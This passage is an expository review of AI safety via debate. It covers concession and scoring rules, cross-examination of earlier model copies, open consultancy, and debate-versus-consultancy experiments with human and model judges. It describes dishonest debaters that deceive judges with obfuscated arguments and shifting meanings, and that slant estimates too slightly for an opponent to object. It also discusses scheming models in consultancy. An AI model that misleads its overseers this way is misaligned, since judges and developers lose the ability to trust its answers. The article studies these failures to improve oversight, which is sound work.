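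The rules as written also leave a loophole when a debater raises several objections. The last round decides the whole debate, so an objection ceded earlier hardly matters once the debaters move on to another. Suppose Alice raises two valid objections to Bob's argument, one plainly fatal and one that is hard to explain. Bob can cede the fatal one and challenge the other, hoping to confuse the judge. Alice would have done better to raise only the fatal objection.

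The judge's second assumption, about objections that nobody raised, can be true and still mislead the judge. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes how a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The debater splits a false claim into two parts so that the mistake is equally likely to be in either, then splits each part the same way. Five rounds of splitting produce 32 steps, one of which is false. Each step is about 97% likely to be true, so an objection to any single step would probably fail, as the judge assumes, but the conclusion is still false. An honest debater who has to guess which half to pursue at each split will find the mistake in only one of 32 debates on average. Barnes and Christiano believed that such arguments were possible for all the physics questions they had been studying.

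### Paying to continue

By then, the team had changed how a debate continues. If the debater who chose the next topic was picked at random, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever their turn came, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could check. Under the new rules, both debaters say after each round whether they will give up a small part of their score for another round. If only one will, that debater chooses the topic. If both will, one of them is chosen at random to pick it, and if neither will, the debate ends.

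A debater should pay for another round when they expect it to gain them more than the fee. By refusing, they accept that the debate may end there, but they do not concede any particular claim. They may have no objections left, or they may know that something is wrong but not where.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring so that debaters could admit doubt. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. A *proper scoring rule* removes this advantage, because a debater maximises their expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

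One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the outcome. When the claim turns out true, the honest debater scores about 0.02 less than the dishonest one. When it turns out false, the honest debater scores about 5.3 more. The honest debater's average advantage is therefore

0.98 × (−0.02) + 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ 0.09.

Under this rule, a debater can concede a 2% chance of being wrong and still come out ahead on average.

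### Rewarding concession directly

Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives conceding its own payoff. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement refutes the previous one, assuming the new statement won't itself be refuted. A debater gains one point for a successful refutation, and the opponent loses two. A debater who concedes neither gains nor loses points. The points add up over the debate, so the game is not zero-sum.

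In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they have found. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a home that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the first system loses two points and the second gains one. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first system gains one point and the second loses two. The second system concedes, and both finish on minus one.

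The expected gain from a reply is *s* − 2*t*, where *s* is the probability that the reply will convince the judge and *t* is the probability that the opponent will then refute it. A debater should therefore reply only if *s* is more than twice *t*, and otherwise concede. Points already lost do not affect this calculation, so a debater caught in a lie has no special reason to keep defending it. In a debate with a single verdict at the end, by contrast, even a slim chance of winning is a reason to keep defending the lie.

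The penalty has to be larger than the reward because a debate may end before anyone can answer a false reply. Suppose the debate ends after each turn with probability *p*, and Bob has a false reply that is certain to convince the judge until Alice refutes it. If the reward and the penalty are both one point, Bob's expected gain is 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, so he expects to gain by lying however small *p* is. If the penalty is two points, his expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

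Demski sees a weakness in the scheme. A debater who expects its opponent to produce convincing but false refutations does best to concede immediately, before losing more points. Honest debaters would also do this when they had no real objection, so the judge could not tell from a quick concession whether the debaters were honest or avoiding further losses. Demski later added a note accepting that the essay gave little reason to prefer this scoring to a zero-sum game.

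In 2026, it was still an open question what a debater should gain by conceding. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, borrows rules from American competitive debating. It would ban new arguments in the closing speeches, so that a critic could not save its best objection until nobody can reply, but it proposes no new way to concede. Ethan Elasky, whose own protocol lets a critic agree at the outset, writes in a comment on the post that conceding makes little sense in a debate between a proposer and a critic unless it is rewarded.

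Elasky also suggests that debaters should make each argument either in their first speech or in direct response to something new. A critic that didn't challenge a faulty step when it first could would then lose the right to attack it later, much as a hearer in Mackenzie's game becomes committed to any claim they don't challenge. This would discourage critics from holding back objections, but it would also penalise a critic that noticed the fault late.

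In the same discussion, David Africa, who has run some debate experiments, reports that AI debaters struggle to argue aggressively and are too eager to agree. A reward for conceding could make that worse, and the judge would then have even less reason to trust a concession.

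## Cross-examination as a way to fix commitments

A concession is more informative if the debater makes it before knowing how the opponent will use it. Cross-examination makes this possible by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to their rules in 2019 because dishonest debaters kept using one phrase in two senses.

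### The ambiguity problem

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion, *Y*, by arguing that *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*. *X* has a weak reading that is true but does not imply *Y*, and a strong reading that would imply *Y* but is false. Alice says she meant the weak reading if Bob disputes *X*, and the strong one if he disputes the step from *X* to *Y*. Barnes and colleagues liken this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

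Their rules made the problem worse by narrowing the debate to a single disputed claim, which the judge saw with little context. The judge couldn't simply penalise vagueness, because an honest debater with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept would also be vague.

One of their physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. Alice argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside.)

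To see what is wrong with this, suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the air weighs almost nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 900 millilitres. At first, 700 of these are ice and 200 are air. When the air escapes, water fills the bubble and the iceberg sinks until 900 millilitres of ice are below the surface. The water level stays the same.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
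|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 700 ml | 900 ml | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and any air inside it | 900 ml | 900 ml | No | Yes |

Alice needs a "yes" in both of the last two columns, but neither meaning has both. Bob could explain this to the judge, but he would have very few words to do it in, and the judge already finds displacement confusing. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably, and they expected the problem to get worse with less familiar concepts.

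### Questioning an earlier copy

Under the new rules, Bob can question a copy of Alice as she was just after she wrote her argument. The copy knows nothing that happened afterwards, including which of her claims Bob attacked. This is easy to arrange with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that it is enough to query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its input.

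The question and the answer may each be up to 200 characters. Bob can put the same question to about ten fresh copies and choose which answer to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Bob quotes.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. There are three cases:

1. *The copies usually answer "only the ice".* Bob can grant that this displacement increases. He attacks the next step, because the water spills over only if the total displacement increases.
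2. *The copies usually answer "the ice and the air".* Bob attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The air doesn't sink with the ice but escapes.
3. *The copies refuse to answer, or say that neither description is right.* Bob rephrases the question to meet their objection. If they still won't answer, he quotes them to show the judge that Alice is being evasive.

In the first two cases, if Alice switches to the other meaning after seeing where Bob has attacked, he can quote a copy that contradicts her. The copies can't agree on a convenient answer, because they can't communicate and don't know which answer will turn out to be convenient. Alice therefore has to settle on one meaning from the start or risk contradicting herself.

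The third case is less secure because it depends on the judge recognising evasion, which judges had struggled to do in the earlier free-form debates. Barnes and colleagues only hoped that Bob would win in this case, and thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still get around the rules.

An ordinary commitment store contains what a speaker has said. Cross-examination lets Bob add what Alice would have said earlier if he had asked. This makes it harder for her to evade his questions, but it may penalise a debater who honestly changes its mind. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to rule against a debater if there is compelling evidence that it has lied or misled. If Alice has noticed a mistake since the system saved the copy, her new answer will contradict the old one, just as a dishonest answer would. The judge would need some other sign that she was correcting herself.

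*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which Bob questions a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. This version would also let debaters inspect each other's internal workings, including those of earlier copies, and show the judge any evidence of deception they find.

### A pool of agreed claims

Bob can also use cross-examination to find out which claims are not in dispute. Before arguing about the iceberg, he might ask Alice's copy whether a floating object displaces its own weight of water. If the copy says yes, both debaters accept the claim and the judge can take it as true. Barnes and colleagues hoped debaters would build a pool of such claims before the main debate, much as lawyers stipulate facts before a trial.

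A debater who is deciding whether to concede an objection already knows how it affects their case, and can concede only points that do little damage. A copy from earlier in the debate has less information, but it is still trying to win, and a capable model may guess the purpose of a question. If it gives a noncommittal answer about a claim for that reason, Bob can quote the answer whenever Alice later relies on the claim.

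Like a stipulated fact, an agreed claim may be false. If both debaters are wrong about the physics of floating objects, they add a false claim to the pool of agreed claims, and neither has a reason to dispute it later.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder questions. With perfect debaters, the original debate game can settle any question in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues used cross-examination to extend this to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and which complexity theorists believe is larger. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so a debater could not write it out for the judge.

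For example, suppose a map has 2<sup>100</sup> countries, and a short rule determines which of them share a border. Alice claims that she can colour the map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. She can't list every country's colour, because the list would have about 10<sup>30</sup> entries. If Bob could question only Alice, she could make up each colour when he asked for it, choosing one that fitted her previous answers.

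With cross-examination, Bob picks a border and asks one copy of Alice for the colour on one side and another copy for the colour on the other. Neither copy knows what the other was asked. Suppose Alice's claim is false. If her copies all answer from the same colouring, it must give two neighbours the same colour somewhere, and Bob asks about that border. If they use different colourings, copies that Bob asks about the same country will sometimes disagree. Either way, the judge only has to compare two short answers.

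Barnes and colleagues use a long computation to make the argument. Alice describes the state of the computer at the start, middle and end, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. If each state is too long for the judge to read, Alice can describe the middle one so vaguely that it fits either half. Bob can ask copies of Alice about individual bits, which lets him treat her as if she had written out every state in full. He keeps halving the computation until the dispute is about a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check.

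Both arguments assume that Bob has unlimited computing power and knows everything Alice knows. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real models could use shortcuts to come close enough, but later in 2020 they called that hope "overly optimistic". A real Bob might be sure that no colouring exists without knowing which border would show that Alice's is invalid, so he wouldn't know what to ask. Cross-examination doesn't help against arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, because the copies can't locate it either.

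Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a more modest result, in which an honest debater with a realistic amount of computation can win even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out her whole argument step by step, Bob points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, but the argument must be one that people could have verified by reading all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates that, in a similar setting, the judge has to read an amount of the debate that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds just a few bits.

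### Worries about the incentives

Alice wants her copies to give the same answer every time, so that Bob can't catch them in a contradiction. She also wants an answer that Bob can't predict and prepare to attack, which is hard because he is a copy of the same model.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, a team loses if its members make different moves, and teammates can't agree on a move in secret. If one team always plays rock, the other can predict this and play paper. If teammates each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. They could move randomly and still match if they shared a secret coin or die, but the game doesn't include one.

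The team thought that, for this reason, debate with cross-examination had no equilibrium. If so, training might never converge, which matters because the case for debate relies on what debaters do at equilibrium.

They also worried that a dishonest debater might use questions to delay or confuse the debate and force a draw. Even without such tactics, ten attempts at each question give a debater ten chances to find an awkward answer. Honest copies may word their answers differently, and selective quotation could make those differences look like contradictions.

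People can't copy themselves, so the team devised substitutes to test the rules with human debaters. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can ask to return to the earlier round, where the opponent commits to an answer and the debate restarts. In another, which the team had not tried, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the relevant point and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers, and their team wins the debate if Alice's partner correctly guesses which one came from Bob's partner. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, which gives any debater who expects to lose a reason to demand the test.

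Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but their evidence came from working through examples, not from measuring how often judges were right with and without it.

A debater that never contradicts itself may still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater correctly arguing that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can choose its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance was to blame, although nobody has asked about the cause.

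In Holland and colleagues' mathematical version, Alice estimates a probability in each round, and Bob objects if her estimate is too far from his own. Alice can shift every estimate slightly in one direction, by too little for Bob to object. This hardly changes her chance of winning, but the information she conveys adds up over the rounds. Holland and colleagues let Bob also challenge her average error over several rounds. Because random errors tend to cancel out while a consistent slant remains, Bob can detect a slant half as large by checking four times as many rounds. The longer record takes the judge more work to check.

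### Questions from judges and other models

Other protocols use questions too, but few of them make a debater accept anything the other side has claimed:

| Who asks | Who answers | What the answers provide |
|---|---|---|
| A debater | An earlier copy of its opponent | Commitments, including concessions |
| The judge | A debater who knows the whole debate so far | Mainly information |
| The judge | A single consultant | Mainly information |
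| The judge | A single model that has committed to its data in advance | A check against that commitment |
| A model | Another model that has explained its answer | A test of consistency |

In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges could say what they believed so far, ask questions and make requests between turns. This can bring out a missing quotation or direct the debaters to whatever confuses the judge. But the debater who answers knows which claims are under attack, so it can choose the more convenient meaning of an ambiguous phrase. The opponent may quote the answer later, but the answer doesn't show what the debater originally meant.

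Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges, while earlier studies had found no benefit. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they attributed this difference to judges' questions, longer debates and a wider gap in knowledge between judge and debaters. Their experiment changed all three at once, so it can't show how much the questions contributed.

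*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of judges' questions separately, using three-round debates. People judged either a finished transcript or a debate in which they could comment or ask questions after each round. Accuracy was identical in the two versions, which surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to benefit from directing the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. When language models judged debates on a larger set of 400 questions, letting a model question the debaters slightly reduced accuracy.

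This may be because an opponent already asks most of what a judge would ask. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater defending the right one had argued weakly, in many cases by choosing poor quotations. A judge who can't see the story may not know which quotation to ask for instead.

Questions may matter more in consultancy, where there is no opponent to raise objections. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate in consultancies with more rounds, because consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive. They suggest that questioning may have made the judges less inclined to go along with the consultant, but they didn't test this explanation. Human judges most often erred in consultancy by failing to get the important quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

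Elasky and colleagues also let the judge ask questions in preliminary runs with a single model. They found no significant effect on accuracy and left the questions out of their main experiments. Neither their judges nor those of Khan and colleagues could question earlier copies of the debaters, so these results don't show whether cross-examination in the stricter sense would help.

Questioning a single model carries a further risk, because its answers influence what the judge asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* deals with this by requiring an answer to pass a series of checks before the judge accepts it. Each check has a known maximum chance of letting a false claim through, and that limit must hold however the model has steered the conversation.

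*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) fixes a single model's commitments without using copies. When the model's answer depends on thousands of small human judgements, the model sends the judge a checksum, a short value calculated from the whole list of judgements, before any questioning. The judge later asks for a few entries and checks them. The model must also prove that its list matches the checksum, so it can't rewrite the list to suit the judge's questions. In this version, the method works only if a few wrong entries would not change the final answer, since the judge will probably miss an isolated error. The model makes no concessions because it has no opponent.

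Models can also question each other without a debate. *LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023) proposed this as a way to expose factual errors. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that tests whether a model's explanation of an answer is consistent with its later answers. The system breaks the explanation into simple statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It then uses these to write yes-or-no questions, along with the answers that would be consistent with the explanation. For example, if Alice's model had explained that the iceberg's displacement includes the air, the system might ask whether removing the air changes what counts towards the displacement. A "no" would reveal an inconsistency, but not whether the explanation or the answer was wrong, and a model that was consistently mistaken would pass the test.

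## Assigned positions, chosen positions and critics that may agree

Most experiments on debate and consultancy have assigned positions, so a debater can argue consistently for a wrong answer because the experimenters told it to. Some later experiments let models choose their positions, and debate's advantage over consultancy depends a good deal on whether positions are assigned or chosen.

### Why experimenters assign positions

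Assigning debaters opposite answers guarantees a dispute, whereas capable models that choose their own answers often agree. In a February 2026 study, Elasky and Nakasako let two copies of a model each write their own solution to programming problems. On one set of problems, both copies of the stronger model they tested were right 82% of the time. An experimenter studying how judges handle disagreement would have to discard most of those debates.

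Assigning positions also lets experimenters study a debater they know is lying, without waiting for one to lie by chance. Developers worry about a system that knows the right answer but argues for another. If one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, a judge who guesses is right half the time, which gives a clear baseline.

In consultancy, the same rule makes half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer, so consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. Models may also argue badly for the wrong answers they are assigned. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment at New York University in which people who couldn't program judged questions about code. The researchers dropped the experiment mainly because they couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. A judge may reject such arguments only because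 the model is bad at lying.

### Debate against consultancy in 2023 and 2024

Michael and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by using people as debaters, most of them from the university's debating team. They collected 250 debates and consultancies in which people argued and 163 in which GPT-4 did. People judged all of them. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models argue, with both people and weaker models as judges. They also measured how well judges did with no help. Because they selected for persuasiveness, the figures below are for their most persuasive debaters.

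| Year | Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | Language models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | Language models | Weaker models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate won by ten points or more in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, with GPT-4 in 2023, the difference was too small to be significant. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught the model in a bad lie could tell it was defending the wrong answer, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts.

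Human consultants were much better at deceiving the judge, succeeding 40% of the time when they defended a wrong answer. Half the consultants had to do so, and overall accuracy was 74%, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer. That is slightly better than debate's 84%, so consultancy's whole disadvantage came from the consultants who had to lie.

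Suppose instead that consultants were right 80% of the time and that judges reacted in the same way. Their accuracy would be

0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 60% ≈ 82%,

which is close to the figure for debate. This is only a rough guide. Judges would trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, and a consultant's honest mistakes may be harder to spot than lies that an experimenter has assigned at random.

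### The case for letting the consultant choose

In March 2024, Fabien Roger proposed a different baseline in a post called *Open consultancy*. The consultant chooses which answer to defend, and developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Roger argues that this can work even with a scheming AI system, meaning one that secretly pursues its own goals, because training would push it towards whichever answer is easiest to defend.

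Suppose, for example, that the judge accepts the best case for the right answer 70% of the time and the best case for the wrong answer 60% of the time. If experimenters assign the two answers equally often, the judge is right 70% of the time when the consultant defends the right answer and 40% of the time when it defends the wrong one, or 55% overall. If the consultant chooses its own answer, and training has made it as convincing as possible, it will always defend the right one, because the judge accepts that case more often.

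Developers could then use the consultant's answer and ignore the judge's verdict, which would still be wrong 30% of the time. In a comment on the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Roger confirms that the idea was for developers to trust the consultant once they had trained it.

The scheme turns a slight advantage for the truth into a reliable answer, but on a question where the wrong answer is slightly easier to defend, the consultant will choose it every time.

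Akbir Khan doubts that the truth has any such advantage when the judge hears only one side. He says he could make a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. The consultant would then have no reason to prefer the true answer. In a debate, the judge compares both arguments and can accept only one, and Khan attributes the truth's advantage to this comparison.

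### Open consultancy and open debate

Kenton and colleagues tested both ideas in 2024, in an experiment with about five million model responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The experiment used nine sets of questions of three types. In some sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In others, everyone saw the same text, such as a mathematics or logic problem. One set included images.

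Debate beat consultancy on every set when positions were assigned. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of debate's lead over consultancy came from lying consultants misleading the judge.

The experimenters then created open versions without running any new conversations. They asked the arguing model each question directly and recorded its answer. For *open consultancy*, they kept only the consultancies in which the model had happened to defend that answer. For *open debate*, they labelled the debater defending that answer the protagonist and the other the antagonist. The antagonist still had to argue against the model's own answer.

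The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The results were:

- In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.
- In open debate, the judge was slightly worse at accepting correct answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones.
- Overall accuracy was no higher in open debate. On questions with an article, open consultancy did better.

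These results are compatible because the consultant was usually right. Suppose it is right on 88 questions out of 100. A judge who believes everything scores 88 and catches none of the 12 mistakes. A more critical judge who catches half of the mistakes but also rejects ten correct answers scores only 84. The credulous judge is better for somebody who wants an answer today. Kenton and colleagues care more about the mistakes when the judge is used for training, because rewarding a mistake teaches the model to repeat it.

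Judges also did worse when the consultant argued for a wrong answer it would have chosen than when it argued for one assigned at random. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a model gets wrong on its own are harder, so the judge is also more likely to get them wrong. Tests that assign wrong answers may therefore overstate how well a judge would catch wrong answers in practice.

The open versions have two limitations. Every model was told to defend a particular answer, so the experiment couldn't show how a model would argue if it knew it had a choice. Roger's argument also requires consultants trained to be convincing, and these were not. He raised this point himself and accepted that testing it would probably mean training new models.

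### Arguing with and against one's own beliefs

A model that chooses its position may not choose the one it believes. Carro and colleagues (2025) first measured which side each model leaned towards on questions with no agreed answer. They then described to the model a judge who held the opposite view, and let the model pick a side to argue. The models tended to pick the judge's side. A consultant trained only to convince might do this even more, since the judge's existing opinion is often the easiest to defend.

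Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed. Yet arguments against the model's own beliefs won in pairwise comparisons of quality. If the first result holds for questions with a right answer, assigned debates slightly favour whatever the model already believes, which helps the judge when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues returned to assigned positions to compare human and AI judges. Their topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general view and ten pairs of specific statements. For supersonic passenger aircraft, for example, the false view was that none had ever existed. One debater might have to argue that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research into supersonic flight, and the other that it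 restricted an existing market.

Without the rule that each debater must keep to its general view, the debater with the false statement could describe research that took place and never deny that the aircraft were flying. The rule gives the judge a real disagreement, but only because the experimenters have banned the more truthful position between the two views.

Each judge picked a statement before and after reading the arguments, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written:

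| Judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People gained 16 points from debate and nothing from consultancy, but the debate group started ten points lower and finished only about nine points ahead. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's gain and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant, while Claude Sonnet 4's loss was not.

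Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start from the true or the false general view. When Claude Sonnet 4 started from the false view, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy. When it started from the true view, debate raised its accuracy slightly and consultancy lowered it from 92% to 75%. A debate in which the two sides must disagree always includes an argument for what the judge already thinks, and Claude seems to have relied on that argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 4% to 20% after debates when it started from the false view.

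### Letting both sides choose

Kenton and colleagues suggested a version of debate in which both debaters freely choose which answer to defend, so they might defend the same one. In Elasky and Nakasako's February study, an early attempt at this version, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one.

The worst failures came when two models each proposed a wrong solution. In one set of programming problems, the judge was right in 62% of such cases after hearing two separate consultants, but in only 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako thought that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that at least one must be right.

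Much of this apparent false agreement came from faulty problems, where the debaters had sometimes agreed on a reasonable answer. One problem required a program that produced a series of dates, including both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January there are ten dates, but the automatic test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten and the judge accepted them, so the test marked everyone wrong. Elasky and colleagues later reviewed all 1,140 problems in the original collection and found at least one defect in 646.

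The main experiments, published in May 2026, used problems with more reliable answers: 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic, a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. Each then spoke twice, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. No model had to defend a solution it thought was wrong, so consultancy no longer had that handicap.

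### How the experiment scored judges

Plain accuracy would have been misleading because most solutions were correct. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge can be 60.8% accurate by accepting all of them without checking any. The experimenters therefore used *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 for how well a judge identifies one kind of case:

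F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 score for identifying correct solutions and its F1 score for identifying wrong ones. A judge that accepts every solution scores 0.76 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

The percentages reported for Gemini on the 120 puzzles allow a full calculation. The proposer solved 75 puzzles and got 45 wrong.

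| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 22 of 45 | 10 of 45 |
| F1 for correct solutions | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| F1 for wrong solutions | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it previously accepted, which is the more valuable kind of improvement for training.

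### When a critic helped

Debate raised macro-F1 on three of the five pairs of models and had no measurable effect on the other two:

| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge sees only the solution | Critic's own score | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
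| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

(The critics' scores follow from how often each critic was right to agree or disagree.)

Elasky and colleagues put debate's gains over consultancy at 7 to 16 points, where a point is 0.01. For the larger Qwen models, the gain fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge was given simpler instructions, because these made the judge better at consultancy and hardly affected debate.

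They explain the pattern by two conditions. The first is that *the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.* The critic was better by at least 12 points in all three successful pairs, and was not better in the other two. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough. When the experimenters replaced the judge of the larger Qwen debaters with a model as strong as the critic, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3. The stronger judge could find most of the mistakes by itself.

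*The judge must also check what the critic says.* In one programming problem, a program had to build a tree whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals smaller than any tree could have. The judge worked out the minimum itself and found that the program failed on a three-node example that neither debater had mentioned.

The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, dismissed a critic's correct objection that a program failed when its input was zero. It wrote that the program handled zero as a special case, although the code had no such case, and reported 99% confidence in its verdict.

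To see how common this was, the experimenters had Claude Opus review a sample of verdicts. Even when the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking in only 31% of debates, compared with 82% of consultancies. The judges in the three successful pairs did their own checking in at least 91% of debates. No person verified Claude Opus's labels, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

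The experiment had only five pairs, and in each one the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it can't show which matters more. The judges that checked the critic may also just have been more capable models.

*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems and reported that debate beat consultancy on five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of the new successes was gpt-oss, whose judge scored 0.68 in consultancy and 0.75 in debate. But the judge also scored 0.75 when it saw the solution without any arguments, so here the critic only made up for the damage done by the proposer's defence of its own work.

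### Rebuttals and a question about the metric

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later speeches did not measurably change macro-F1, and in the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without those speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. Since neither model could change sides, the later speeches could not show the judge that one had persuaded the other. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

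A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections in a comment on the June results. One was that judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers get a higher F1, even if they are guessing. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40. Judges accept more solutions in consultancy, so the metric could have favoured debate.

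Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen models on code, where the judge accepted 86% of solutions in consultancy and 79% in debate. Guessing at those rates would produce a difference of about one point, but the actual difference was 14. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by about 8 points for this pair of models and 11 for each of the two pairs that solved puzzles.

The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an adversary, so the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading procedure with extra steps. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial debate. Their results show that a second opinion can help a weak judge assess honest mistakes. They provide much less evidence about a proposer and critic who both want to mislead the judge, the case that assigned liars were meant to imitate.

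### What the critic's agreement did to the judge

All the critics were more likely to miss a real fault than to invent one, although for the smaller Qwen critic the numbers were close. The reported figures give these rates:

| Critic | Wrong solutions it endorsed | Share of its endorsements that were wrong | Correct solutions it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | 22% | 12% | 1% |
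| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 27% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 37% | 19% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | 51% | 26% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | 53% | 21% | 4% |

Two of the five critics endorsed more than half of the wrong solutions they saw. In the reviewed transcripts, 85% to 100% of the wrong endorsements came from critics who had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem. On a puzzle, for example, the critic would check that the grid followed the proposer's rule without asking whether the rule was right. The proposer had not yet argued for its solution, so the solution alone misled these critics.

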